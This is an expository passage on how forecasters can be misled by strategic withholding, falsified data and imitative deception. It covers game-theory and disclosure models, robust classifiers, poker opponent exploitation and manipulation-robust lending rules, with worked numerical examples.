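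This result requires buyers to take precise reports seriously. If they ignored everything the salesman said, he would have no reason to disclose anything, but Milgrom thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore useful information.

### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that the forecaster can verify what a rival discloses. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations and laws against false advertising might prevent a salesman from lying. Rivals in war face no such laws. A missile test in view of foreign instruments is hard to fake, but a rival can invent a figure for its steel output. In that case, even a weak rival can lie instead of staying silent.

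Disclosure must also have no downside for the rival. Smith describes models from 1982 and 1983 in which it does have one. If proving its success rate hurts a rival as much as appearing 10 points weaker would, rivals with rates below 20% stay silent, and the forecaster estimates their rate at 10%. A rival at exactly 20% is indifferent, because disclosing would raise the forecaster's estimate by 10 points but do harm equivalent to losing 10. For a secret weapon the downside can be very large, because an enemy who learns how the weapon works may be able to counter it.

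The forecaster must know which way the rival wants the estimate to go. If every rival wants to look weak, the same reasoning works in reverse, and silence suggests strength. A rival that wants to frighten its neighbour and reassure its creditors may have no consistent preference, and then the forecaster has no obvious worst case to infer from its silence. The economists Harbaugh and To point out in *False Modesty* (2005) that announcing good news can make someone look mediocre when the audience has its own information about them, because people who only just qualify as good have the most reason to announce it.

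Finally, the forecaster must infer that withheld data is probably unfavorable, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where one player held information that another had to guess. The informed players disclosed good results and withheld bad ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. An intelligence analyst may not get repeated feedback, since a rival's secrets may come out only when a war starts.

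Some selective reporting can persist even if the forecaster is fully sceptical. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer isn't fooled on average but still cannot tell a product with many strong points from one with only a few.

### Innocent silence

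The accounting scholar Ronald Dye raised the most damaging objection in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). He asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He answered that a manager may have nothing to disclose and no way to prove it. Milgrom's proof assumes that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom had mentioned relaxing this assumption but did not pursue it.

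Suppose that 25 of the 100 rivals have never tested their missiles. Their average rate is 50%, and they are silent because they have no results. Rivals with bad results can now hide among them. Under the equilibrium condition in Smith's lecture, all tested rivals with rates below 33% stay silent. There are 25 of these, with an average rate of 17%, so the whole silent group averages 33%. A rival with a rate of 33% therefore gains nothing by disclosing it, and the process that exposed everyone in the earlier example stops.

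| Share of rivals with no results | Rivals stay silent if their rate is below | Share of silent rivals that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | none |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |

Even if only one rival in a hundred has an innocent reason for silence, about nine others can conceal their data by staying silent too. A forecaster can infer less from silence when innocent silence is more common. An adversary can therefore protect its secrets by making gaps in its reporting look routine, for example by often failing to report harmless results.

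Smith thinks that Dye's model fits drug companies, because outsiders often don't know whether a trial has produced results yet. When managers clearly have the information, as with the contract terms that firms black out in their filings, he thinks the cost of disclosure is a more likely explanation. Neither model explains how often managers volunteer bad news, which they may do to earn a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits.

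### Applicants who leave out a bad score

The same problem affects machine learning systems that judge people on information they supply. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of American college admissions, where applicants can take the SAT, the ACT or both. A college that receives only a high ACT score can't tell whether the applicant took just the ACT or also took the SAT and hid a low score.

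In their example, the college would ideally accept applicants who took only the ACT and scored high, but reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because the second group would withhold their SAT scores. Given how common each kind of applicant is, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting everyone who sends only an ACT score. Some good applicants who took only the ACT are therefore rejected because others might be hiding a low SAT score. If everyone took both tests, the college could reject incomplete applications, so the problem depends on some scores being missing for innocent reasons, as it does in Dye's model.

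Krishnaswamy and colleagues designed three classifiers that never reward an applicant for leaving something out:

- MINCUT labels each combination of answers "accept" or "reject" so as to make the fewest errors. If it accepts an incomplete application, it must also accept every fuller one that an applicant could turn into it by hiding something. This is the best possible method if the college knows exactly how common each combination is, but with limited data it tends to learn accidents of the sample.
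- Hill-climbing trains several simple classifiers, each of which uses its own set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. Each learns in turn from the applicants whom all the others reject. The system accepts anyone whom at least one classifier accepts, so extra information can't hurt.
- Incentive-compatible logistic regression adds up points for an applicant's features. No feature can earn negative points, and a blank earns zero, so leaving something out never raises the total.

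They tested these on records of credit applications from four countries, adjusted so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the values at random to create gaps that weren't deliberate. The ordinary method in the table is a logistic regression that fills each gap with an average or typical value. Both methods used all the available features, with numbers grouped into ranges.

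| Data | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, applicants withhold | Incentive-compatible regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants withheld data, the ordinary method did no better than guessing in Poland and Taiwan. An applicant gains by leaving a feature blank whenever the value filled in for it is more favorable than the true one, and each extra feature gives another chance to do this. The protected method lost between 0.4 and 3 points of accuracy on honest applicants, which seems small compared with the ordinary method's loss under withholding.

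The protection was less valuable with only four features. In that setting, hill-climbing was the most consistent of the three, but on the Australian and Polish data it did no better than the ordinary method, even when applicants withheld data. The values used to fill in missing data in those two datasets happened to count against applicants, so few could gain by withholding. MINCUT did badly with many features, scoring between 50% and 55%.

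All three classifiers learned from truthful records, and applicants withheld data only when the system judged them. Krishnaswamy and colleagues name this as the first assumption that later work should relax. A bank might meet this assumption by using records from before applicants learned how its system worked. A forecaster who studies a hostile state usually can't, because the state also controlled what the forecaster saw in the past. In the experiments, Krishnaswamy and colleagues also assume that nobody forges a feature. They acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with honest gaps in their data, such as immigrants without a credit history.

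### Half-truths

*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies a forecaster who doesn't expect anyone to hide data. In the paper's model, the present consists of many yes-or-no facts, which determine the chances of future events. An adversary sees all the facts and can hide a limited number of them. The forecaster reasons correctly from the rest, but assumes the hidden facts are missing by accident and uses the base rate for each one.

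For example, a forecaster watches 100 army camps and knows that an attack will follow if any camp mobilises. Each camp has a 1% chance of mobilising, independently of the others. One camp mobilises, and the adversary withholds only that camp's report. The forecaster receives 99 true reports of quiet camps, still gives the missing camp a 1% chance of having mobilised, and so forecasts a 1% chance of attack, although an attack is certain.

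Estornell and colleagues proved that, in the worst cases, hiding facts can distort beliefs as much as lying can. A forecaster who suspected the adversary of hiding data would do better. Suppose 99 camps are seen to be quiet and data on one more is missing. If cloud hides a quiet camp 5% of the time and the adversary always hides a mobilised one, the chance that the missing camp is mobilised is about 17% (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05)). This is 17 times the naive estimate of 1%. It doesn't prove an attack is coming, but it might justify sending another aircraft.

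They also found that the best choice of facts to hide can be extremely hard to compute, and that even a roughly good choice can be infeasible to find. These results offer a forecaster limited reassurance because they describe the hardest cases. The best choice is easy to compute when each fact adds a fixed amount to the chance of an event, and a simple method of hiding one fact at a time worked well on randomly generated examples. The adversary in the case of the camps can choose what to hide without any calculation.

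### Modes kept for war

Armed forces record the radar and radio signals of possible enemies in peacetime, and use the recordings to program equipment that recognises and jams them. A state can undermine this work by building radars with extra frequencies or pulse patterns that its crews do not use until war, so more peacetime recording will not reveal them. The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms calls these wartime reserve modes, a term that also covers operating procedures and countermeasures.

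During the Second World War, Britain developed strips of metal foil, codenamed Window, that filled radar screens with false echoes. It held them back for more than a year, largely because it feared Germany would copy them and use them against British defences. Germany had developed similar strips and kept them secret for the same reason. When the Royal Air Force first used Window, over Hamburg in July 1943, it lost 12 of 791 bombers, a much smaller share than on its earlier raids on the city.

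The disclosure argument has little force here. Demonstrating a reserve mode destroys most of the mode's value, so states that have reserve modes stay as quiet as states that have none. Secrecy also limits training, because crews can't practise openly with equipment that they must not switch on. A state that accepts this limit is protecting an advantage, and need not want its enemy to believe anything in particular. The enemy may still be misled if its engineers assume that jammers that work against every recorded signal will work in war.

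### China's youth unemployment figures

On 15 August 2023, China's National Bureau of Statistics suspended publication of its monthly urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24. The last published rate, for June, was a record 21.3%. The bureau said it needed to improve its survey, and raised the question of whether to count students looking for work.

The bureau almost certainly still had the data, since it kept publishing the overall urban rate from the same labour survey. Dye's explanation for silence, that there may be nothing to disclose, therefore does not apply, so a forecaster could reasonably have inferred that the rate was still high, but not how high.

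The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 with a December rate of 14.9% that excluded students. Joining the old and new series would show a steep fall in unemployment that came at least partly from the new definition. The bureau's explanation has some basis, because a student who wants a part-time job is in a different position from a jobless graduate, although international standards count both as unemployed. The bureau also kept publishing in August 2024, when the new rate reached 18.8%, its highest level up to then. That is some evidence against a simple policy of hiding bad news. The timing of the suspension still suggests that embarrassment played a part, but it can't show whether the bureau meant to mislead anyone.

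### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. Forecasters track it because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 in 2020 but left it out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Developers of openly released models have often disclosed more, as Meta did with Llama 3.

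Outsiders now have to estimate much of this from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the computing capacity available to five leading developers. The estimates combine research, training and serving customers, so they do not show how much capacity went into a particular model. In a related analysis, an Epoch AI researcher writes that he has no great estimate for each of the five companies, but knows enough to estimate their share of the world's AI compute.

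Some information comes out through other channels. OpenAI has disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts into a number of chips. Epoch AI also notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending on research compute in the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. Disclosures like these can partly restore the worst-case bounds. Training compute has no natural maximum, but a company can't run more chips than it has power for, so its power capacity limits how much compute any one model could have used.

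The gaps also affect counts of large models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The count includes only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate, so an earlier model could have passed the threshold unnoticed, and the true number could be higher. Epoch says that at much lower thresholds the total could easily be four times its projection.

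These omissions are hard to interpret as Grossman and Milgrom suggest, because a developer may want different audiences to believe different things. A high compute figure might impress investors but attract regulators, since the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models above a certain threshold. A low figure might suggest either efficiency or a shortage of chips.

Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold the figure, since it would help competitors work out what it takes to build a similar model. A developer that withholds it fits the definition of an adversary to those competitors, because it gains if they guess wrong. The missing figure also worsens the forecasts of researchers who track AI progress, but it is less clear that the developer gains from their errors.

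## From a manipulated forecast to a bad strategy

A company that misjudges a competitor's training compute loses nothing until it acts on the mistake, perhaps by buying chips it doesn't need. Many errors cause no loss because the same action is best across a wide range of forecasts. An adversary who wants to do harm therefore has reason to manipulate the forecast only in ways that would change the company's decision.

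### Errors that change a decision

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) simulates an attack of this kind. A company must decide whether to place an advertisement on a web page. The advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per visitor, so it is profitable only with more than about 105 visitors. The company's model forecasts about 80 from past traffic. If an adversary lowered the forecast to 40, it would do no harm, because the company would still not advertise. Raising it to 106 would be a smaller change, but the company would then spend 100 to earn about 76.

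Naveiro's adversary is an insider who adds fake visits in the last 20 periods before the decision, enough to push the forecast over the threshold. In a second simulation, a supermarket decides how much of a product to stock for a weekend, and three weeks of false sales figures reduce its best order from 136 units to 116. Both companies checked each new figure against their model's prediction, but this did not catch the false data.

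Naveiro's adversary, unlike the one in Alfeld and colleagues' gas price simulation, will accept any forecast that leads the company to make the wrong choice. But the adversary has to know the company's model, its data, and what it gains from each option, and few outsiders would know all of this.

In a decision like the advertiser's, a very small forecast error can't do much damage. If the true forecast is 104 and an adversary raises it to 106, the company makes the wrong choice but loses only about 1. Its expected loss is never more than 0.95 times the forecast error.

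The same limit is less reassuring when the stakes are high. Suppose a surprise attack would do 100 times as much harm as a needless mobilisation, and mobilising would prevent all of it. A government should then mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 1%. If an adversary lowers the government's estimate from an accurate 3% to 0.5%, the estimate changes by only 2.5 percentage points, but the government doesn't mobilise and faces an expected loss three times the cost of mobilising.

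The limit can fail altogether when an opponent sees the decision and reacts to it, because a slight change in one side's strategy can completely change the other's reply.

### A poacher who acts like someone else

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a wildlife agency and a poacher. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. The agency is the leader here. It protects two areas but can patrol only one at a time, so it decides how often to patrol each. The poacher learns these frequencies and then chooses an area to attack.

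The poacher's payoffs change during the year with black market prices. When he is "type A", he gains much more from a successful raid on area 1 than from one on area 2, and when he is "type B", he gains the same from either. The agency knows both sets of payoffs and thinks the two types are equally likely, but it can't tell which one it faces.

| Agency patrols | Poacher attacks | Agency's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
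|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the agency does best to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time and area 2 one quarter, or (3/4, 1/4) for short. The poacher's expected payoffs are then:

area 1: 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0

area 2: 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0

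By convention, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, because the leader could break the tie with a tiny change of strategy. So type A attacks area 1, and the agency gets 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Against type B, the agency's best strategy is (1/2, 1/2), which gives both sides 0.

The agency's best strategy against type A is to patrol area 1 75% of the time. If it patrols there even slightly more, the poacher moves to area 2, and the agency's payoff falls from 0.5 to about −0.5. A tiny error about the poacher's payoffs could therefore reduce the agency's payoff by about one unit. The agency can leave a margin for error by patrolling area 1 only 70% of the time, which reduces its payoff to 0.4.

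To find out which type it faces, the agency could spend 60% of its patrol time in area 1 for a while and see which area is attacked. An honest type A would attack area 1, and type B would attack area 2. But if type A also attacks area 2, the agency will conclude that he is type B and switch to patrolling each area half the time. He then attacks area 1, as type B would, and earns 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1 per raid instead of the 0 he would have earned by being honest. The agency gets 0 instead of 1/2.

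To pass as type B during the test, type A attacks area 2 and earns −0.2 per raid, when he could have earned 0.6 from area 1. He gives up 0.8 per raid during the test and gains 1 per raid afterwards, so he benefits overall if the agency relies on the result for about as long as it spent testing. A longer test would increase the total he gives up by pretending. Type B has no reason to pretend to be type A, because he would earn −1/2.

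### Removing the incentive to pretend

The agency can prevent the imitation by changing how it treats an apparent type B. It still plays (3/4, 1/4) against a poacher who acts like type A. Against one who acts like type B, it patrols area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B prefers to attack area 2. The agency's payoff against type B drops only from 0 to −0.005. But a type A who wants to pass for type B must now attack area 2 too, which earns him 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × (−1) = −1/3, less than the 0 he gets by being honest.

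| Agency's approach | Payoff against type A | Payoff against type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the poacher's behaviour at face value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore his behaviour and use one patrol plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow for imitation | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

This policy works only if the imitator keeps behaving like the type he is imitating. A type A who passed for type B and then attacked area 1 would again earn about 1. The attack would reveal his type, and the agency could go back to (3/4, 1/4), but only after the raid. Gan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a follower always behaves like the type he is imitating. That assumption is reasonable if the agency keeps watching and adjusts quickly, but much less so if a single raid could empty the area.

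### A lie that helps both sides

A follower's deception can also leave the leader better off. Gan and colleagues show this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player, the leader, commits first. If both players cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower always does better by defecting, so the leader defects too, and both get −2.

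Now suppose the follower deceives the leader into believing that he values mutual cooperation at 1. The leader cooperates, expecting the follower to do the same. If the follower does, both get −1. But the follower is tempted to defect, which would give him 0 and the leader −3, so the leader gains only if the follower cooperates.

The lie in this example also works only if the leader commits to a single action. A leader who can commit to a probability of cooperating would cooperate only half the time, because that is enough to make the imaginary follower cooperate. The leader would then get −0.5 and the real follower −2, which is no better for him than honesty. The follower would do better to claim that mutual cooperation was worth only slightly more than 0 to him, because the leader would then have to cooperate nearly all the time. A deceiver may therefore have to calculate how large a lie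 to tell.

### Finding the best lie

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, proved that a follower can always do this calculation in polynomial time, which means that the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game. This holds even when the follower can pretend to have any payoffs at all, rather than choosing between two types as in the poacher example. A false set of payoffs might leave the leader with several equally good strategies, some of which don't suit the follower. They showed that the follower can avoid this by choosing payoffs that make a single strategy best for the leader, while giving up only an arbitrarily small part of his gain.

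In the proof, the follower behaves as if he would answer any leader strategy except the one he wants her to play with the reply that hurts her most. This works if the strategy he wants gives her at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does. If it gives her less, she will play the strategy that guarantees her the maximin value instead. For the wildlife agency, that value is about −0.0025. Type A's disguise left the agency with 0, so no consistent lie could have lowered its payoff much further.

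The leader's task is harder. Gan and colleagues proved that finding the best policy against imitators is NP-hard, so probably no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Even a rough approximation is infeasible in the worst cases. The difficulty comes from the number of types, so a leader who faces only a few can compute the best policy efficiently.

The two results assume different opponents, so they don't show that deceivers have a built-in advantage. The follower can easily compute his lie because the leader believes everything she observes, while the leader with the hard problem faces followers who reply optimally to her policy. The follower also has to know the leader's payoffs, and an adversary in a real conflict may be as unsure of those as the leader is of his.

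### Teaching a pattern and punishing the reply

In a repeated game, a deceiver can stop pretending once the other side has changed its strategy. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes a poker player who starts very cautiously and turns aggressive when he suspects that his opponent has begun to exploit his caution. He need not have planned this, since a run of poor cards can make anyone look cautious, and a player who notices this may decide to use it.

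Rock-paper-scissors shows the risk of relying on a forecast of an opponent's moves. Suppose an opponent has played rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. The best response, meaning the strategy with the highest average score if this model of the opponent is right, is to play paper every time. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, it scores 0.4 per round on average. But an opponent who expects paper can play scissors and win every round.

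Exploitability measures this danger as the amount a strategy can lose, compared with the safest one, to an opponent who knows it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1 per round. Playing each move with probability one third has an exploitability of 0, but it gains nothing from an opponent who overuses rock.

In this game, the opponent can teach a false pattern without losing anything on average, whereas the poacher had to give up 0.8 per raid to establish his disguise. While the learner plays at random, the opponent's choices don't affect the average result, so he can play rock as often as he likes. Once the learner switches to paper, the opponent plays scissors and keeps winning until the learner notices.

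Honest errors are much less dangerous than a planned switch. Ganzfried and Sun prove that if no payoff is larger than *M*, the opponent has *N* actions, and the model is wrong about the probability of each by less than *δ*, then the learner's expected payoff differs from the forecast by less than *MNδ*. In rock-paper-scissors, errors of less than 0.01 in each probability can change the payoff by at most 0.03. The bound doesn't apply to the poacher example, where a tiny error mattered a great deal, because the proof assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed and the poacher changes his when the patrols change.

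### The restricted Nash response

A learner can compromise by assuming that its model is only probably right. To compute a restricted Nash response, the learner imagines that the opponent follows the model with probability *p*, and otherwise plays freely to beat the learner. If *p* is 0, the answer is the safest strategy, and if *p* is 1, it is the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner chooses the strategy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

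*p* × (gain if the model is right) − (1 − *p*) × (exploitability)

With the opponent who seems to favour rock, there are three answers, depending on *p*:

| Assumed chance that the model holds (*p*) | Strategy | Gain per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.83 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.27 | 0.33 |
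| Above 0.83 | Always paper | 0.40 | 1 |

The strategy in the middle row has two thirds of the best response's gain and one third of its exploitability. It never plays scissors, which would often lose because the opponent plays so much rock, but it plays some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors. A learner could also gain 0.27 by playing the best response two thirds of the time and the safest strategy the rest of the time, but its exploitability would then be 0.67, twice as high.

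Ganzfried and Sun consider the restricted Nash response too conservative because it assumes that an opponent who departs from the model will play perfectly against the learner. They would rather guard against strategies close to the model. That seems right when the learner has slightly misjudged the opponent. It would be a poor defence against an opponent who has been teaching a false pattern, since he intends to end up far from the model and has had time to prepare his reply.

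The compromise can be even more favourable in a more complex game. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested it in Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker often used in research. Against an opponent who called bets far too often, a restricted Nash response with *p* = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. This is a favourable case, because the learner had an exact model of the opponent. The figures also varied a lot between opponents, and against one who made only mild mistakes, any strategy with low exploitability gained almost nothing.

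### Checking the worst case before playing

A learner doesn't normally have an exact model, and an opponent may be feeding it a false one. Li and Huang therefore designed a system that checks each new strategy before using it:

1. The system counts the opponent's actions and compares them with how often a perfectly safe player would take them. It treats a difference as real only when chance is very unlikely to explain it.
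2. It builds a cautious model from these differences, using the smallest size that fits the data.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model at several values of *p*.
4. For each strategy it considers, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it. It uses a strategy only if this is within a set budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main tests.

The last step doesn't use the model. A false pattern can lead the system to choose a strategy that gains nothing, but it can't make the expected loss exceed the budget.

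They tested this with an opponent who displayed a strong false pattern and then played the best reply to whatever the system did. In the hardest of five runs, the system lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. Without the budget, the same system lost 1.25 chips per hand, and its expected loss was 3.24 chips on some hands.

Their main comparison used 24 opponents with built-in flaws, and 800 hands per match:

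| Method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, safest strategy otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the worst-case check | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Most of the safety in this table comes from the restricted response rather than the check, since the version with a fixed *p* also stayed within the budget. That version did so by luck, because nothing in the method keeps exploitability within the budget. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed *p* of 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248.

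The system also gained less than a fifth of what was available, because it takes many hands to confirm a flaw that shows up only as a slight bias in many situations. In a separate test on 12 opponents of this kind, it found an exploitable flaw in only one within 800 hands and in seven within 5,000 hands, but a general can't wait for thousands of battles to find an enemy's flaw.

The check requires a game small enough to solve. To find the worst case, the system has to go through every possible deal and sequence of bets and work out the opponent's best reply at each point. Leduc has only 288 distinct situations in which a player might have to act, and the check took about three milliseconds. In full-sized poker, researchers usually have to merge similar situations to make the calculation possible, so the result would be approximate. The same search can't be done for wars and markets, because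 there is no complete list of their moves and payoffs.

The check also relies on the rules of the game being right, though not on the model of the opponent. An army that believed a false count of enemy missiles would calculate its worst case for the wrong game. The budget therefore protects against deception about an opponent's strategy, but not about his capabilities.

### Decision rules that expect manipulation

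When a forecaster deals with thousands of people instead of one opponent, it can measure how easily they manipulate the evidence and design its prediction rule to account for this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried this in Kenya, where many lenders analyse applicants' phone use to decide whom to lend to. Such lenders have reason to worry about manipulation. In 2015, Bloomberg reported that a man had used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then taken $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

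The method starts from a simple model of the applicant. Suppose an applicant gains *β* for each call they make, and making *d* more calls than usual costs them *cd*²/2 in money and trouble. They gain most by making *β*/*c* extra calls. If *c* were the same for everyone, all applicants would add the same number of calls, and the lender could subtract that number from each applicant's count. But *c* differs from person to person, so a high count may mean that someone is a good borrower or merely good at gaming the rule.

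Björkegren and colleagues choose the rule that will fit best after people have responded to it, whereas an ordinary method chooses the one that best fits how people behave when nothing depends on their behaviour. Their approach tends to shift weight from behaviours that are easy to fake towards those that are harder to fake, even if the latter were originally less informative.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid small rewards instead. In some weeks the rewards did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for one behaviour chosen at random, such as sending texts, which showed how easily people could change it. According to the paper's online appendix of August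 2026, the measured cost *c* was about 14 times as high for making calls as for sending texts. In the model, a typical person paid one cent per action would send about 29 extra texts a week, or make only about two extra calls.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. Some participants learned only what the app was predicting. Others also saw the exact formula and could use sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn them.

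Björkegren and colleagues found that the rules that anticipated manipulation were more accurate on average than ordinary ones. Revealing the formula worsened the ordinary rules' performance by 23% and the new rules' by 9.3%. Both figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put the second figure at about 8%.

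The benefit probably depends on what the lender wants to predict. The appendix uses the measured costs to forecast each rule's performance. For income, revealing the formula would raise an ordinary rule's typical error from $3.57 to $3.88 but hardly change the new rule's. For intelligence, both rules would do about equally well whether or not the formula was revealed.

This approach should suit lenders, welfare agencies and search engines, which deal with many people and can run experiments on them. It would be harder to use against a hostile state, because an army can't pay its enemy to move tanks at random to learn how hard that is. The army might instead estimate the difficulty of deception by asking engineers how long a convincing decoy takes to build. In Kenya, the researchers also asked people hypothetical questions about changing their behaviour. Estimates of difficulty based on the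 answers were far from the measured values, but an income rule based on those estimates would still have had an error of only $3.64 with the formula revealed.

### Retraining on the results

Companies more often keep their rules secret and retrain them when accuracy falls. Each new rule then learns from behaviour that the previous rule provoked. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, the first of which is the most informative but also the easiest to fake:

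| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,001 times | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Rule that anticipates manipulation | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The ordinary rule relies on the first behaviour, so people fake it. Faking makes that behaviour uninformative, so the retrained rule relies on the other two. People then fake those and stop faking the first. The first behaviour is informative again by the time the next rule is trained, and the cycle continues. Every rule looks accurate on the data used to train it, so a developer who checked only those data would expect each new version to work.

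Keeping the old data helps. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, where each new rule learned from all previous rounds, the error fell from 3,961 to 626, then to 8.4 and 4.4. The paper emphasises that the error took more than a thousand rounds to approach the 1.94 achieved by the rule that anticipated manipulation, but nearly all of the improvement came in the first three. The researchers chose these simulations to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, so the results don't show how often such failures happen.

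Retraining can also preserve the effect of a manipulation that has ended. Suppose poachers set ten snares a month in each of the agency's two areas, and the share of an area's snares that rangers find equals the share of their time they spend there. With equal patrols, they find five in each. One month someone reports five fictitious snares in area 1, so the records show ten and five. If the agency divides its patrols in proportion to the records, area 1 now gets two thirds of them. The next month every report is genuine, but rangers find 6.7 snares in area 1 and 3.3 in area 2, so the agency keeps the two-to-one split, and the same happens every month after that.

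The agency can correct this error by dividing the number of snares found in each area by the share of patrol time spent there, which gives the true figure of ten for both. But if the false reports had led it to stop patrolling area 2 completely, it would have no data from there to adjust.

### The price of distrust

A forecaster who responds to deception by ignoring all evidence an adversary could have tampered with can also lose useful information. In the poacher example, an agency that ignores the poacher's behaviour gets an average of 0, the same as when he deceives it. In Leduc, a player who always uses the safest strategy can't lose on average, but gives up the 1.17 chips per hand available against the flawed opponents. Similarly, news forecasters who filter out fabricated stories lose genuine ones too.

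People may distrust evidence too much even when nobody has manipulated it. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices but knew that some traders might be trying to mislead them. Managers made too little use of the information that prices still contained when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies when there were none. An adversary who can't move a price may therefore still do some harm by letting people think he has moved it.

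## Detecting manipulation

A forecaster who could tell which evidence an adversary had tampered with would have no reason to distrust the rest. Finding out involves asking whether the data are unusual, whether someone manipulated them, and who did it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The V-1 component numbers of June and July 1944 were unusual because they did not fit the rate of launchings, but nobody had manipulated them. The 99 reports of quiet army camps looked ordinary, although an adversary had hidden the hundredth.

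A statistical test can show that new data differ from what honest data usually look like. Honest data can also change for many reasons, so to tell whether someone manipulated the data, the forecaster needs to know how they were produced. Identifying who did it requires evidence about people. If a weather satellite reports false temperatures, the culprit could be the agency that runs it, a saboteur on the staff, or an outsider who broke into the ground station, and the false values might be identical in all three cases.

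How much the forecaster needs to know depends on what it plans to do. It can stop using a reading that is probably wrong without knowing why, but a government that wants to retaliate has to know who was responsible for the manipulation.

### How many observations a test needs

Suppose an adversary adds the same amount to every reading in a series. The forecaster averages the readings and raises an alarm if the average is too high. The test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change.

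If single readings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm has to sit 1.645 of these smaller units above normal. For 90% of the manipulated averages to exceed it, the shift must be another 1.282 units larger. This gives:

readings needed = (1.645 + 1.282)² / shift² ≈ 8.56 / shift²

| Shift, in standard deviations | Independent readings needed | Time, at one reading a quarter |
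|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9 | just over 2 years |
| 0.5 | about 34 | almost 9 years |
| 0.2 | about 214 | over 50 years |
| 0.1 | about 856 | over 200 years |

An adversary who halves the shift quadruples the time the forecaster needs to detect it. The adversary may also need to maintain the shift for only a few quarters before an important decision. With three manipulated readings, the test has about a 53% chance of detecting a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the chance is about 10%, not much above the false-alarm rate.

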